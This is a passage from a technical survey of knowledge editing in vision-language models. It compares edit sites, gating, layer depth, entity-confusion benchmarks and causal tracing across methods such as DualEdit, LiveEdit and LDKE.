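Edits at text positions scored 2 points higher than edits at image positions on visual questions, but 11 points lower on captions. One possible reason is that the answer to a visual question is often only a word or two, while a caption has to describe much more of the picture. This result comes from a single model, and text-position edits might do better on captions at a layer other than 16.

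Using both adapters worked best on both tasks, but it beat the better single adapter by only 0.5 points on questions and 2.9 on captions. An editor who can use only one adapter for both tasks would do better with the one at image positions.

### What the gate contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the same pair of adapters in BLIP-2 with and without the gate. These are the scores on visual questions:

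| Score (%) | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Text generality | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Image generality | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Text locality | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Image locality | 72.0 | 99.9 |

The first three scores are the same to two decimal places, so the gate must have opened for practically all the edited and rephrased inputs. For unrelated images, let $p$ be the share of inputs for which the gate opens and $d$ the share of those inputs whose answers then change. Image locality is

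$$1 - p\,d.$$

Without a gate, $p = 1$, so $d = 0.28$. If $d$ stays the same with the gate, an image locality of 99.89% means that $p$ is about 0.004, so the gate opened for roughly one unrelated input in 250.

The gate had a much larger effect on locality than the choice of position. Without the gate, the single-position edits differed by at most 9 points in image locality. Adding it raised image locality by 29 points for text positions at layer 16 and by 22 points for image positions at layer 19, bringing both to 99.9%. The gate also raised text locality at text positions to 100%, which removed the main advantage of image positions on visual questions.

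The gate had less room to improve results on captions, because image locality was already 92.1% without it. According to the paper's text, the gate raised the average caption score by 16.2 points, but the table shows a rise of only 1.6 points, from 96.4% to 98.0%.

A gate could protect other edit sites too. For example, an editing method could keep the original connector alongside an edited copy and use the copy only when a new input resembles the edit. Comparing DualEdit with ordinary connector fine-tuning therefore mixes the effect of the edit site with the effect of the gate. With a gated connector, the model would sometimes have to run twice, because the choice of connector depends on a hidden state from the backbone, which runs after the connector.

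SERAC also has a gate, a classifier that decides when an edit applies, but its image locality on BLIP-2's visual questions was only 0.3%. MMEdit is an easy test for DualEdit's gate because its unrelated items differ from the edited one in both image and question. A harder test would pair the edited question with a photo of another building and check whether the gate stays closed. MultEdit also lacked this test.

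### How much depth matters

Both VisEdit and DualEdit worked best in the middle or somewhat later layers of BLIP-2's 32-layer backbone. The table shows results on visual questions. DualEdit ran without its gate, and the average covers reliability, both kinds of generality and both kinds of locality.

| Editor and layer | Reliability (%) | Image locality (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisEdit, 0 | 95.1 | 84.5 | 93.6 |
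| VisEdit, 10 | 96.4 | 85.8 | 94.7 |
| VisEdit, 19 | 98.8 | 92.3 | 97.5 |
| VisEdit, 25 | 97.5 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| VisEdit, 30 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| DualEdit, text 1 and image 2 | 93.5 | 31.3 | 74.9 |
| DualEdit, both 5 | 96.7 | 26.9 | 76.5 |
| DualEdit, both 10 | 98.0 | 67.7 | 88.6 |
| DualEdit, text 16 and image 19 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 91.4 |
| DualEdit, both 30 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 |

DualEdit's edits at early layers were reliable, and their low averages come almost entirely from changes to unrelated answers. A good gate could prevent most of those changes. If the edit at layer 5 had perfect locality, its average would be 97.9%, less than a point below the full DualEdit. Such a gate might be hard to build, because the last token's hidden state may not yet contain enough information at layer 5. The model could instead run once to decide whether the edit applies and again to apply it.

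VisEdit's result at layer 0 also helps explain why connector edits did poorly. At that layer, the adapter changes visual tokens that the backbone has barely processed, if at all, yet it reached 95.1% reliability and 84.5% image locality. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2's connector on the same benchmark, reliability was about 61% and image locality about 8.5%. Precise edits are therefore possible near the point where the image enters the backbone, at least for an editor trained on thousands of examples.

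The results at layer 30 were weak for a different reason, as the edits often failed to produce the new answer. Few attention blocks remain after that layer to carry a change from an image position to the last token. But this doesn't explain why DualEdit scored 55.0% and VisEdit 86.2%, because DualEdit can also change text positions. VisEdit trained for up to 200,000 iterations and DualEdit for up to 50,000, which may account for some of the gap.

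Other work also favours middle or late layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) changed hidden states in text-only models and got more consistent results from a range of middle-to-late layers than from the final layer alone. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* measured how LLaVA-1.5's layers responded to weight edits. The responses at visual and text tokens peaked close together in the deeper layers.

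### Storing many edits

The VisEdit and DualEdit experiments tested one edit at a time. LiveEdit, a later method from some of the same researchers as VisEdit, stores a separate small module, or expert, for each edit. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* gives the change to a hidden state $h$ as

$$h' = h + \sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h U_e^\top)\,V_e,$$

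where $U_e$ and $V_e$ are the two thin matrices for edit $e$. The change applies to both image and text positions in one layer. LiveEdit first discards edits whose visual features don't match the new image, then sets each remaining weight $w_e$ by how closely the questions match. In BLIP-2, it worked best at layer 21.

After 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5 on visual questions, LiveEdit had 92.9% reliability and 96.4% image locality. As with DualEdit, much of the locality came from deciding when to apply an edit. When the researchers gave all visually matching edits in BLIP-2 equal weight, image locality fell from 97.4% to 75.7%.

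Das and Jena (2026) reported 96.9% reliability and 98.2% image locality for their method, DSCA, in the same 1,000-edit test. DSCA groups inputs into concepts and edits each concept within its own small set of directions in the hidden space, keeping these sets almost orthogonal to each other. It changes a combined representation of image and text, so its results don't show whether it is better to edit at image or text positions.

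Choosing edits by visual similarity is risky because images can match in their backgrounds as well as their objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, made 500 edits to correct a model that had confused land birds and water birds. They then tested it on other photos of the same species. LiveEdit was right for 96.2% of land birds photographed on land, but for only 67.7% of land birds with water in the background. Hiding the background raised its overall score from 83.8% to 92.4%. The water may have led LiveEdit to select the wrong stored edits or changed the effect of the right ones.

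## Whether an edit changes what the model recognises or only what it says

Suppose someone edits a model to identify the actor Jack Webb in a photo as Joseph Cotten, another actor. When shown the photo and asked "Who is the actor featured in this image?", the model now answers "Joseph Cotten", and standard benchmarks count the edit as a success. But the model may give the same answer to the text-only question "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", which already contains the right name. Wu and colleagues describe this case and call the failure entity identity confusion.

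In symbols, let $e$ be the original entity, $e^*$ the new one and $x_e$ a text-only question about who or what $e$ is. Confusion means that

$$f(x_e; \theta) = e \quad \text{but} \quad f(x_e; \theta') = e^*.$$

The name is deliberately false because the case comes from VLKEB, but a real correction could go wrong in the same way. If a model mistakes a photo of the Space Needle for the CN Tower, an edit might fix its answer about the photo but also make it call the CN Tower "the Space Needle" in text, where its answers were correct before the edit.

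The edited model may no longer recognise Jack Webb in the photo, or it may still recognise him but have learned a wrong name for him. It gives the same answer to the edited question in both cases, but its answers to other questions can show which one occurred.

| Question | If the model now takes the man for Joseph Cotten | If it has only renamed Jack Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor in this image? | Joseph Cotten | Joseph Cotten |
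| Who is the actor Jack Webb? (no image) | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten |
| Which role is the man in this image best known for? | Holly Martins (Cotten's role) | Joe Friday (Webb's role) |

### How EC-Bench tests an edit

Wu and colleagues built EC-Bench from 1,545 VLKEB edits. It measures reliability, generality and locality as usual, and adds three probes:

- Confusion: a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, rewrote each edited question by replacing the reference to the image with the original entity's name. The score measures how often the edited model gives the new name.
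- Persistence of the old binding: the model sees the edited photo and chooses between a fact about the old entity and one about the new entity. For Jack Webb, the options are "A. joe friday" and "B. holly martins". The old entity's answer is always A, and the score is how often the model picks it.
- Reasoning from the new binding: 2,464 open questions ask for facts that follow from the new identity. For example, after an edit that makes a model take the Belgian flag for Japan's, it should give the country's capital as Tokyo.

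A successful edit should score low on the first two probes and high on the third.

### Results at each site

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone has layers 0 to 31.

| Edit | Reliability (%) | Image locality (%) | Confusion (%) | Old binding (%) | New binding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
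| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 38.7 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 99.9 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| MEND, connector | 70.7 | 48.1 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |

Fine-tuning was almost perfectly reliable at all three sites, but confusion ranged from 99.1% in the last layer to 26.1% in the connector. Standard reliability tests would not detect this difference.

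Wu and colleagues call the edits at layer 5 and at layers 15 to 17 "shallow", although the second group is in the middle of the backbone. In MiniGPT-4, "shallow" means layer 10 for fine-tuning and layers 1 to 3 for MEND. The label therefore covers much of the first half of the network, and a difference between "shallow" MEND and "shallow" fine-tuning could come from the method, the depth or both.

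Editing earlier layers also reduced confusion in MiniGPT-4, but the edits succeeded less often. Moving fine-tuning from layer 31 to layer 10 lowered confusion from 69.7% to 42.3% and reliability from 100.0% to 82.2%. For MEND, confusion fell from 94.2% to 42.9% and reliability from 99.4% to 87.2%. An edit that fails to teach the model the new name for the photo is also unlikely to make it use that name in response to text, so part of the drop in confusion may come from failed edits. The LLaVA results are better evidence because reliability hardly changed between backbone layers.

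MEND reached 70.7% reliability when editing LLaVA's connector, similar to its 65.2% on BLIP-2's connector in MMEdit's comparison. MEND also preserved more answers about other images than fine-tuning the connector did, which fits the idea that it gives up some reliability to protect unrelated answers.

The MiniGPT-4 results can't show whether MEND has the same problem there, because one row in the main table is probably a copying error. The rows for MEND and fine-tuning in the connector have identical scores on all eight measures, including 100.0% reliability and 19.8% image locality. But when Wu and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of the correct tokens, MEND scored 81.9% on the edited question and fine-tuning scored 99.9%.

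### What the confusion score measures

EC-Bench scores each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so partly matching names earn credit. In one case, an edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, and a model that still answers "County Tipperary" gets credit for the first word. The unedited LLaVA's confusion score of 26.1% therefore doesn't mean that it calls Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten" a quarter of the time.

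Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how much this kind of scoring overstates the success of edits in text-only models. On three sets of questions, average reliability was about 96% under the usual scoring, but fell to between 39% and 56% when the models wrote their answers freely and another language model judged them. The two tests also differed in their prompts and in where the answers stopped, so supplying the correct tokens explains only part of the drop.

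Scores close to 100% are harder to dismiss. If a model's top choice is right at every token, it will produce the same name when it writes freely from the same prompt and always picks the most probable token. If no name is longer than eight tokens, one wrong token lowers the score for that edit by at least an eighth, so an average of 99.1% allows errors in at most 7.2% of the names. Late fine-tuning therefore did make LLaVA answer almost all these text questions with the new name.

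The scores in the middle are less clear. If $s$ is the confusion score after an edit and $b$ the score before it, the rise as a share of the largest possible rise is

$$\frac{s - b}{100 - b}.$$

This gives about 26% for fine-tuning at layer 5, 45% for MEND at layers 15 to 17, and 96% to 99% for late edits. These shares show the size of the effect better than the raw scores do, but they don't measure how many answers were confused, because token accuracy can rise when names only partly match.

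Connector edits leave the score on text-only questions at exactly 26.1% because those questions never pass through the connector. The failed MEND edits get the same score as the successful fine-tuning edits, so this score cannot be used to tell whether the model now recognises Joseph Cotten in the photo.

### A link between two actors, or one answer for every actor?

Wu and colleagues conclude that late edits create a false link between the two entities, so the model still recognises Jack Webb but then describes him as Joseph Cotten. The confusion probe alone can't establish this, because its questions are only about the original entity.

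The edited question and the text question both begin with "Who is the actor", so an edited model might answer "Joseph Cotten" to any question that begins this way. A simple control would be to ask "Who is the actor Henry Fonda?" If the answer is still "Joseph Cotten", the edit has done more than link Webb to Cotten.

Tests for this kind of overfitting exist for text-only models. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced the EVOKE benchmark, and *REACT* (2025) describes one of EVOKE's tests as checking whether an edit affects unrelated subjects. EC-Bench has general locality questions but no matching set about other actors, films or towns.

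The general locality scores suggest the answer may differ by method. Fine-tuning LLaVA's last layer changed about 41% of unrelated text answers and 76% of unrelated image answers, so much of its confusion score could come from the model giving the new name indiscriminately. MEND, applied to the last three layers, changed only 19% and 13%, yet its confusion score was almost as high. A specific link between the two names is therefore a more plausible explanation for MEND than for fine-tuning.

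Confusion also occurs with IKE and SERAC, which don't change the model's own weights. Their confusion scores in LLaVA were 66.9% and 75.4%, respectively. With IKE, the model may just copy the new name from the prompt. These results make confusion a less reliable sign of where a model stores its knowledge.

Whether an edit should also change the model's text answer depends on the purpose of the edit. Zhang and colleagues use "misreading" for a wrong fact about the pictured entity. An edit that corrects a misreading should change the text answer too, and Fu and colleagues counted such changes as successes. Because EC-Bench edits bindings, nearly the same behaviour counts as a failure there.

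### Why confusion rises with depth

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned layers at various depths in LLaVA's backbone, one at a time. Confusion stayed fairly flat over the first few layers, rose clearly in the middle layers and approached 100% in the deepest. Reliability was slightly lower at layer 0, perhaps because fine-tuning damages the first layer to process the input.

They interpret the bend in the curve as the point where the model finishes forming its representation of the entity. An edit would therefore change which entity the model recognises if made before this point, and what it says about that entity if made after. They say the representation forms in the shallow layers, citing Venhoff and colleagues, but that study, using probes, found entity representations in LLaVA only in the middle to late layers.

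The advice to edit before the entity has formed could still be right, and late formation would fit the bend in the middle of the curve better than early formation does. But if the entity forms late, an edit at layer 5 would act long before LLaVA has identified anyone, and "shallow" would poorly describe where the binding happens.

Another explanation doesn't need a special layer. Before the edit, the photo question and the text question both lead to the answer "Jack Webb". Near the end of the backbone, the hidden states at the last position probably reflect the model's upcoming answer more than how it reached that answer. If so, an edit that replaces "Jack Webb" with "Joseph Cotten" for one question will also affect the other.

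The rank-one update from the connector example shows how this could produce a steep rise. Let $k$ be the key for the photo question and $x$ the key for the text question. The text question receives a fraction

$$\rho = \frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}$$

of the change made for the photo question. Suppose "Jack" leads "Joseph" by 4 on the text question before the edit, and the full change would shift the difference by 6 towards "Joseph". Confusion occurs when $6\rho > 4$, or $\rho > 2/3$. If $\rho$ rises steadily with depth from 0.2 to 0.9, the answer stays the same through most of the backbone and then switches. Over many edits with different leads, the average would rise in a curve much like the observed one.

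This calculation is a simplification, because later layers can amplify or weaken an early change and fine-tuning doesn't produce a single rank-one update. But the two explanations make different predictions for a model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where probes could read the pictured class from the first layers. The bend should come much earlier in such a model if it is determined by the layer at which the entity forms, but stay in roughly the same place if it is determined by similarity near the output. Comparing the keys for the two questions at every layer would test the second explanation directly.

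### Does the old identity survive?

MEND gives the clearest evidence that an edit can change a name and little else. After MEND edited LLaVA's last three layers, the model almost always named the new entity, but its score for the old binding fell only from 92.2% to 92.1%. Its score for reasoning from the new identity also barely changed.

Moving MEND to layers 15 to 17 greatly reduced confusion but left the old binding at 92.6%. So lower confusion doesn't mean that the model now recognises the person in the picture as someone else. In the Jack Webb case, such a model might answer "Joseph Cotten" when asked for the man's name but "Joe Friday" when asked for his best-known role, and still identify Jack Webb correctly in text.

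Fine-tuning weakened the old binding more, especially in the connector, where the score fell to 51.2%, about what guessing between two options would give. This could mean that half of the edits replaced the old identity completely, or that the model no longer recognised anyone in the edited photos. Any first token other than "A" also counts as a loss of the old binding, so a model that answered "Joseph" to every question would get the ideal score of 0%.

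Encoder edits lowered the score further. Fine-tuning the last encoder layer reduced it from 72.6% to 35.0% in Qwen-VL, and a vision-side edit reduced it from 84.7% to 29.4% in mPLUG-Owl2. But these edits also changed 96% and 88% of the answers to unrelated image questions, respectively. The models may have lost the old identity because the edits distorted how they processed every image.

The questions add some noise. Because the old answer is always A, a model that prefers the letter A will seem to keep the old binding. In the County Tipperary case, the options are "A. munster" and "B. leinster". County Waterford is also in Munster, so a perfectly edited model should choose A, which EC-Bench would count as a failure.

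Reasoning from the new identity improved by 13 to 14 points in LLaVA after fine-tuning at layer 5 and after both kinds of connector edit. This suggests that edits earlier in the model can make the new identity useful for other questions. In MiniGPT-4, however, connector fine-tuning gained only 1.4 points. Image locality was also low in both models, so the gains need to be checked with photos of other actors. If the edited model gives facts about Joseph Cotten for those photos too, its score has improved for the wrong reason.

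Wu and colleagues note that scores for the new binding are usually much lower than scores for the old one, and take this as a sign that the models still recognise the original entity first. The comparison isn't fair, because the old-binding questions have two options and the new-binding questions are open-ended. A model can also score low on the new binding because it recognises the new entity but doesn't know the required fact.

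*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this second problem can be. Its method retrieves the edited fact, adds it to the prompt and trains the model to follow it even when it conflicts with the picture. On multi-step questions, the model used the new entity in its reasoning 96.9% of the time but reached the right answer only 40.8% of the time. A low score on EC-Bench's third probe is therefore weak evidence that the old binding survived. Asking the same questions in text, with the new entity's name, would show how many the model could answer at all.

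### Reading the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which can also show which entity they use. Huang and colleagues gave a reasoning model a photo of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and an edit that identified the building as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored almost perfectly at the token level. But when the model wrote freely, it recognised the UNAM library, noted the conflict and rejected the edit.

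The edit in this case was in the prompt, so the model's reasoning could contradict it. To study the effect more widely, Huang and colleagues separated cases where the picture clearly contradicts the new name, such as a film poster showing the original title, from cases without an obvious conflict. They used another language model to judge whether the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the edited fact. For IKE in Vision-R1, a reasoning model, the success rate on a second photo of the same entity was 57.2% without a conflict and 10.8% with one. In LLaVA-1.5, which isn't a reasoning model, the rates were 99.7% and 92.3%.

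This measure suits edits in the prompt better than edits to weights. A model that had learned to recognise Brasenose College in the photo could answer correctly without citing an edit, and the judge would then mark its answer as a failure.

The multi-step questions are more useful here because the judge checks which entity the model uses to reach its answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL used the new entity in 62.5% of the conflict cases and the pictured one in 26%. With IKE and LiveEdit, models used the new entity at most 0.4% of the time and the pictured one more than 91% of the time. So fine-tuning changed more than the final name in many cases, but the experiment didn't compare edit sites.

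This test is harder to apply to an edited reasoning model. After fine-tuning, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the required format of reasoning followed by an answer, and 27.5% were repetitive or garbled.

### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

An edit could change what a model recognises and still depend on the wrong visual evidence. The model might link "Joseph Cotten" to the lighting or background of the photo used for the edit. Testing the model on another photo from the same film set would not reveal the mistake.

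Wang and colleagues tested for this with WATERBIRD-EDIT, the set of 500 corrections involving land and water birds. Each test photo shows the same species as a photo used in an edit. LiveEdit often failed on land birds near water, and the table also gives the results for water birds and for fine-tuning.

| Bird and background | Photos edited | Photos tested | Fine-tuning (%) | LiveEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
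| Water bird, water | 18 | 115 | 60.9 | 84.3 |
| Water bird, land | 190 | 93 | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| Land bird, water | 107 | 133 | 98.5 | 67.7 |
| Land bird, land | 185 | 159 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| All, background hidden | – | 500 | 87.8 | 92.4 |

The overall scores look reasonable, but both methods did much worse on one group. Fine-tuning did worst on water birds photographed with water, even though the background should help there. The choice of edits probably explains this. Of the 125 edited photos with water in the background, 107 showed land birds, so the model could fit most of them by learning that water means "land bird". That rule would misclassify water birds photographed with water and correctly classify land birds photographed with water, which matches the table.

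LiveEdit made the opposite error, calling many land birds near water "water birds". This may be a return to the original model's answers, since that model had called all 107 of the edited land birds with water behind them "water birds".

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The dataset classes kingfishers as land birds, although belted kingfishers catch fish and often appear in photos with water. Answering "water" for such a photo is reasonable, but the test counts it as an error. The dataset also lists the western meadowlark, a grassland bird, as a water bird.

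The test photos differ from the edited ones in bird and pose as well as background. Hiding the background is a better test of its effect because the bird stays the same. Hiding it raised LiveEdit's score by 8.6 points and fine-tuning's by 2.6, so the background interfered with both, and more with LiveEdit.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with VICE, which leaves the model unchanged and adds retrieved edits and written descriptions of the relevant visual evidence to the prompt. VICE scored 93.4% overall and 88.7% on its worst group. The fine-tuning baseline changed the last layer and LiveEdit changed hidden states in the backbone, so the experiment doesn't show whether edits to the encoder or connector would depend more or less on the background.

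## Choosing a site from tracing results and from the kind of error

Causal tracing estimates which layers a model uses to recall a fact, but a layer can matter for recall without being a good place to change the fact. Many researchers still assume that the layers used for recall are the best ones to edit. ROME and MultEdit both edit layers chosen from traces. Gao and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 in one multimodal model and layers 6 to 10 in two others because Meng and colleagues had found middle layers important in text-only models.

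### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model already knew and did two things with each:

1. They traced the fact by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. Each layer's score was its largest effect at any token, as a share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.
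2. They used ROME to insert a false answer, separately at each of nine layers, and measured how well each edit worked.

If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90 scores 0.875.

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked. The correlation, which should be positive if tracing shows where to edit, was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

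These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the rest, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, as well as other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

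Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together favour "Seattle" over "Portland" by 4. An edit at layer 6 that favours "Portland" by 6 will change the answer to "Portland" if the later layers pass it on unchanged, even if layer 6 had no part in recalling "Seattle". They say this would be surprising, because later layers depend strongly on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the question to future work.

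Tracing did help to choose the token. It pointed to the last token of the entity's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports something similar for text-only models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked best at the traced token, but the best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so the researchers chose layers by testing edits directly.

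A later study, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), suggests that most edits don't need an individually chosen layer. Using only text, Datta et al. edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On most datasets, the single layer was less than 3 points worse. The gap was largest on WikiBio, for which they also report results at the layer that tracing selects.

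| Success of edits on WikiBio (%) | GPT-2 XL | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Best single layer | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Layer selected by tracing | 68.9 | 68.2 |

The first two rows have an advantage because Datta and colleagues chose those layers using the test results. But they found that a good layer chosen on one dataset usually works well on others. The best layer differs between models, so an editor has to search again for each new model.

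### Traced and best-edited layers in vision-language models

No published study seems to have measured this correlation, fact by fact, in a vision-language model. The closest evidence comes from papers that first looked for important layers and then tried edits at several depths.

| Source | Model | Layers that seemed important | Best layer to edit | What the edit changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
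| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | 1–4 | 2 | weights, using the key at "this building" | probability of the new answer |
| *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* | BLIP-2 | later layers | 19 | hidden states at image positions | average of five scores |
| Shi and colleagues | BLIP-2 | different for text and image | 16 (text), 19 (image) | hidden states at text and image positions | average of five scores |

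The important layers and the best layers to edit roughly agree within each paper, but their location varies between papers by more than half the depth of the backbone. The papers also use different models, editors and measures, so the table can't show which depth is best in general.

The agreement within papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns averages across facts. Hase and colleagues object that tracing a single fact doesn't help to choose which layer to edit for that fact, and none of these papers tested whether it does.

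The choice of layer also depends on what is measured. Wu and colleagues could fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 reliably at nearly any depth, but confusion between entities rose steeply in later layers. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* looked only at edits to LLaVA-1.5 that had worked on the edited question. Of these, 28.6% failed to carry over to rephrased questions or altered images, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% did both. Someone who chooses a layer by reliability alone would miss these failures.

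A direct test would trace each fact and edit it at every layer, using the same model and method throughout, and would score generality and locality as well as reliability. Tracing is slow, but the test would be feasible. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports tracing times of about 6.5 and 9.5 minutes per example, so tracing 652 facts would take three to four days.

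### LDKE: choosing layers for each edit

The same paper introduces LDKE, which replaces tracing with a much faster score and uses it to choose new layers for every edit. The model runs once on the photo and question. At each layer $l$, LDKE takes the hidden state at the last token of the question just before and just after the MLP block, and converts both into next-token probabilities as if they came from the final layer. The layer's score is

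$$c_l = \log P_l^{\text{after}}(y^*) - \log P_l^{\text{before}}(y^*),$$

where $y^*$ is the new answer. LDKE then edits the $k$ layers with the highest scores. It considers only the second half of the backbone, because an earlier tracing study had found the strongest effects there. Scoring the layers takes about 5 milliseconds.

Because of the logarithm, the score measures relative gains. Suppose layer 20 raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.02 to 0.06 and layer 30 raises it from 0.40 to 0.60. Their scores are $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so LDKE ranks layer 20 higher, although layer 30 adds five times as much probability.

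A causal trace locates the layers behind an answer that the model already gives, whereas LDKE's score identifies layers that already favour the new answer, before the model gives it. If the new answer is false, no layer is likely to store it as a fact, and a high score may only mean that the layer promotes city names in general. Like the scores behind DECODE and VisEdit, LDKE's score also omits indirect effects on later layers.

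The developers compared three ways of choosing layers while keeping the editing network the same. This is the closest there is to a direct test of tracing in a vision-language model. They used FGVEdit, where some further questions about the photo should get new answers after the edit ("related") and others should keep their old answers ("unrelated").

| Layers edited | Reliability (%) | Related questions (%) | Unrelated questions (%) |
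|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Selected by causal tracing | 95.2 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Selected by LDKE's score | 96.0 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

The caption names Gemma 3 as the model, but the first row matches the paper's InternVL3.5 results for MEND, so the test probably used InternVL3.5. The traced layers and LDKE's layers both did better on related questions than the last three layers. So tracing helped somewhat here, but the result doesn't show that the traced layers were the best choice. LDKE's lead over tracing is only 1.3 points, and the paper gives no error bars.

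After LDKE chooses the layers, a network similar to MEND's produces the weight changes. A classifier then determines whether to use them for each new input. It takes the last token's hidden state just before the first edited layer and passes it through a small trained network. If the result has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the edit, the model continues with the edited weights, and otherwise with the original ones. Because this happens before any edited layer, the model doesn't have to run twice.

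Training the classifier is worthwhile because the untrained hidden states are hard to separate. In BLIP-2, their average similarity to the edit was 75.4% for related questions and 67.7% for unrelated questions about the same photo. After training, the figures were 69.7% and 30.0%.

| Score on FGVEdit (%) | Reliability | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 12.6 | 35.9 |
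| BLIP-2, MEND | 98.0 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| BLIP-2, LDKE | 97.0 | 61.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MEND | 88.2 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LDKE | 95.2 | 53.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MEND | 94.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, LDKE | 96.0 | 73.3 | 23.5 |

LDKE improved on MEND in both columns for all three models. In BLIP-2, most of the gain was on unrelated questions, which suggests that the classifier helped more than the choice of layers. But on VLKEB, LDKE also raised portability from 37.7% to 45.2% in Gemma 3 and from 9.1% to 18.6% in InternVL3.5. The classifier can only switch an edit off, so these gains probably come from the choice of layers or from how the researchers trained the editing network.

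LDKE is unsuitable for a series of edits, because its reliability fell almost to zero after ten in a row. The developers attribute the drop to the editing network, which learned to change the original model's weights and stops working as those weights drift.

### Editing several parts at once

Zhou and colleagues' method in M2Edit edits the image encoder, connector and backbone together. It chooses the layers by trial edits instead of tracing, which fits Hase and colleagues' advice to treat locating a fact and changing it as separate problems. When the method was limited to one part of BLIP-2, it worked best in the backbone.

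Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, compared combinations of sites on their medical benchmark, M3Bench. They stored each edit as a LoRA adapter that switches on only when a new input resembles the edit. In HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, they first varied the depth of the edit in the language backbone, then added the connector and finally the image encoder to the edited sites.

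Editing the late backbone layers gave the best overall balance, while editing the middle layers as well improved generality. Editing the connector along with the late layers helped, with little downside. Editing the encoder too brought no consistent gain and made the results less stable. The experiment never edited the connector or encoder alone, so its results don't show how editing either one compares with editing the backbone.

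M3Bench also includes a test that pairs the edited question with a different image, which the evaluations of MultEdit and DualEdit lacked. BalancEdit, a method that applies an edit only to inputs close to it, preserved only 34% to 52% of the correct answers across four medical models after a series of edits. Medical images may be unusually hard to separate, since the average similarity between hidden states in these models was about 0.8. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a gate that researchers have tested only on unrelated questions.

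In audio-language models, the encoder seems to be a better place to edit than the backbone. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 78.8 for editing the audio encoder, 71.4 for editing the backbone and 79.7 for editing both. Editing both was hardly better than editing the encoder alone. These results may not carry over to facts about pictures, but the backbone is evidently not the best site in every multimodal model.

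### Three errors about one photo

An editor can also choose a site from the kind of error instead of from tracing results. For example, a model might name the wrong city when given a photo of the Space Needle. Three questions can narrow down the cause.

| Error | "What is this building?" (photo) | "Which city is the Space Needle in?" (text only) | "Which city is this building in?" (photo) |
|---|---|---|---|
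| (a) Wrong building | CN Tower | Seattle | Toronto |
| (b) Wrong fact | Space Needle | Portland | Portland |
| (c) Right fact, but only in text | Space Needle | Seattle | Portland |

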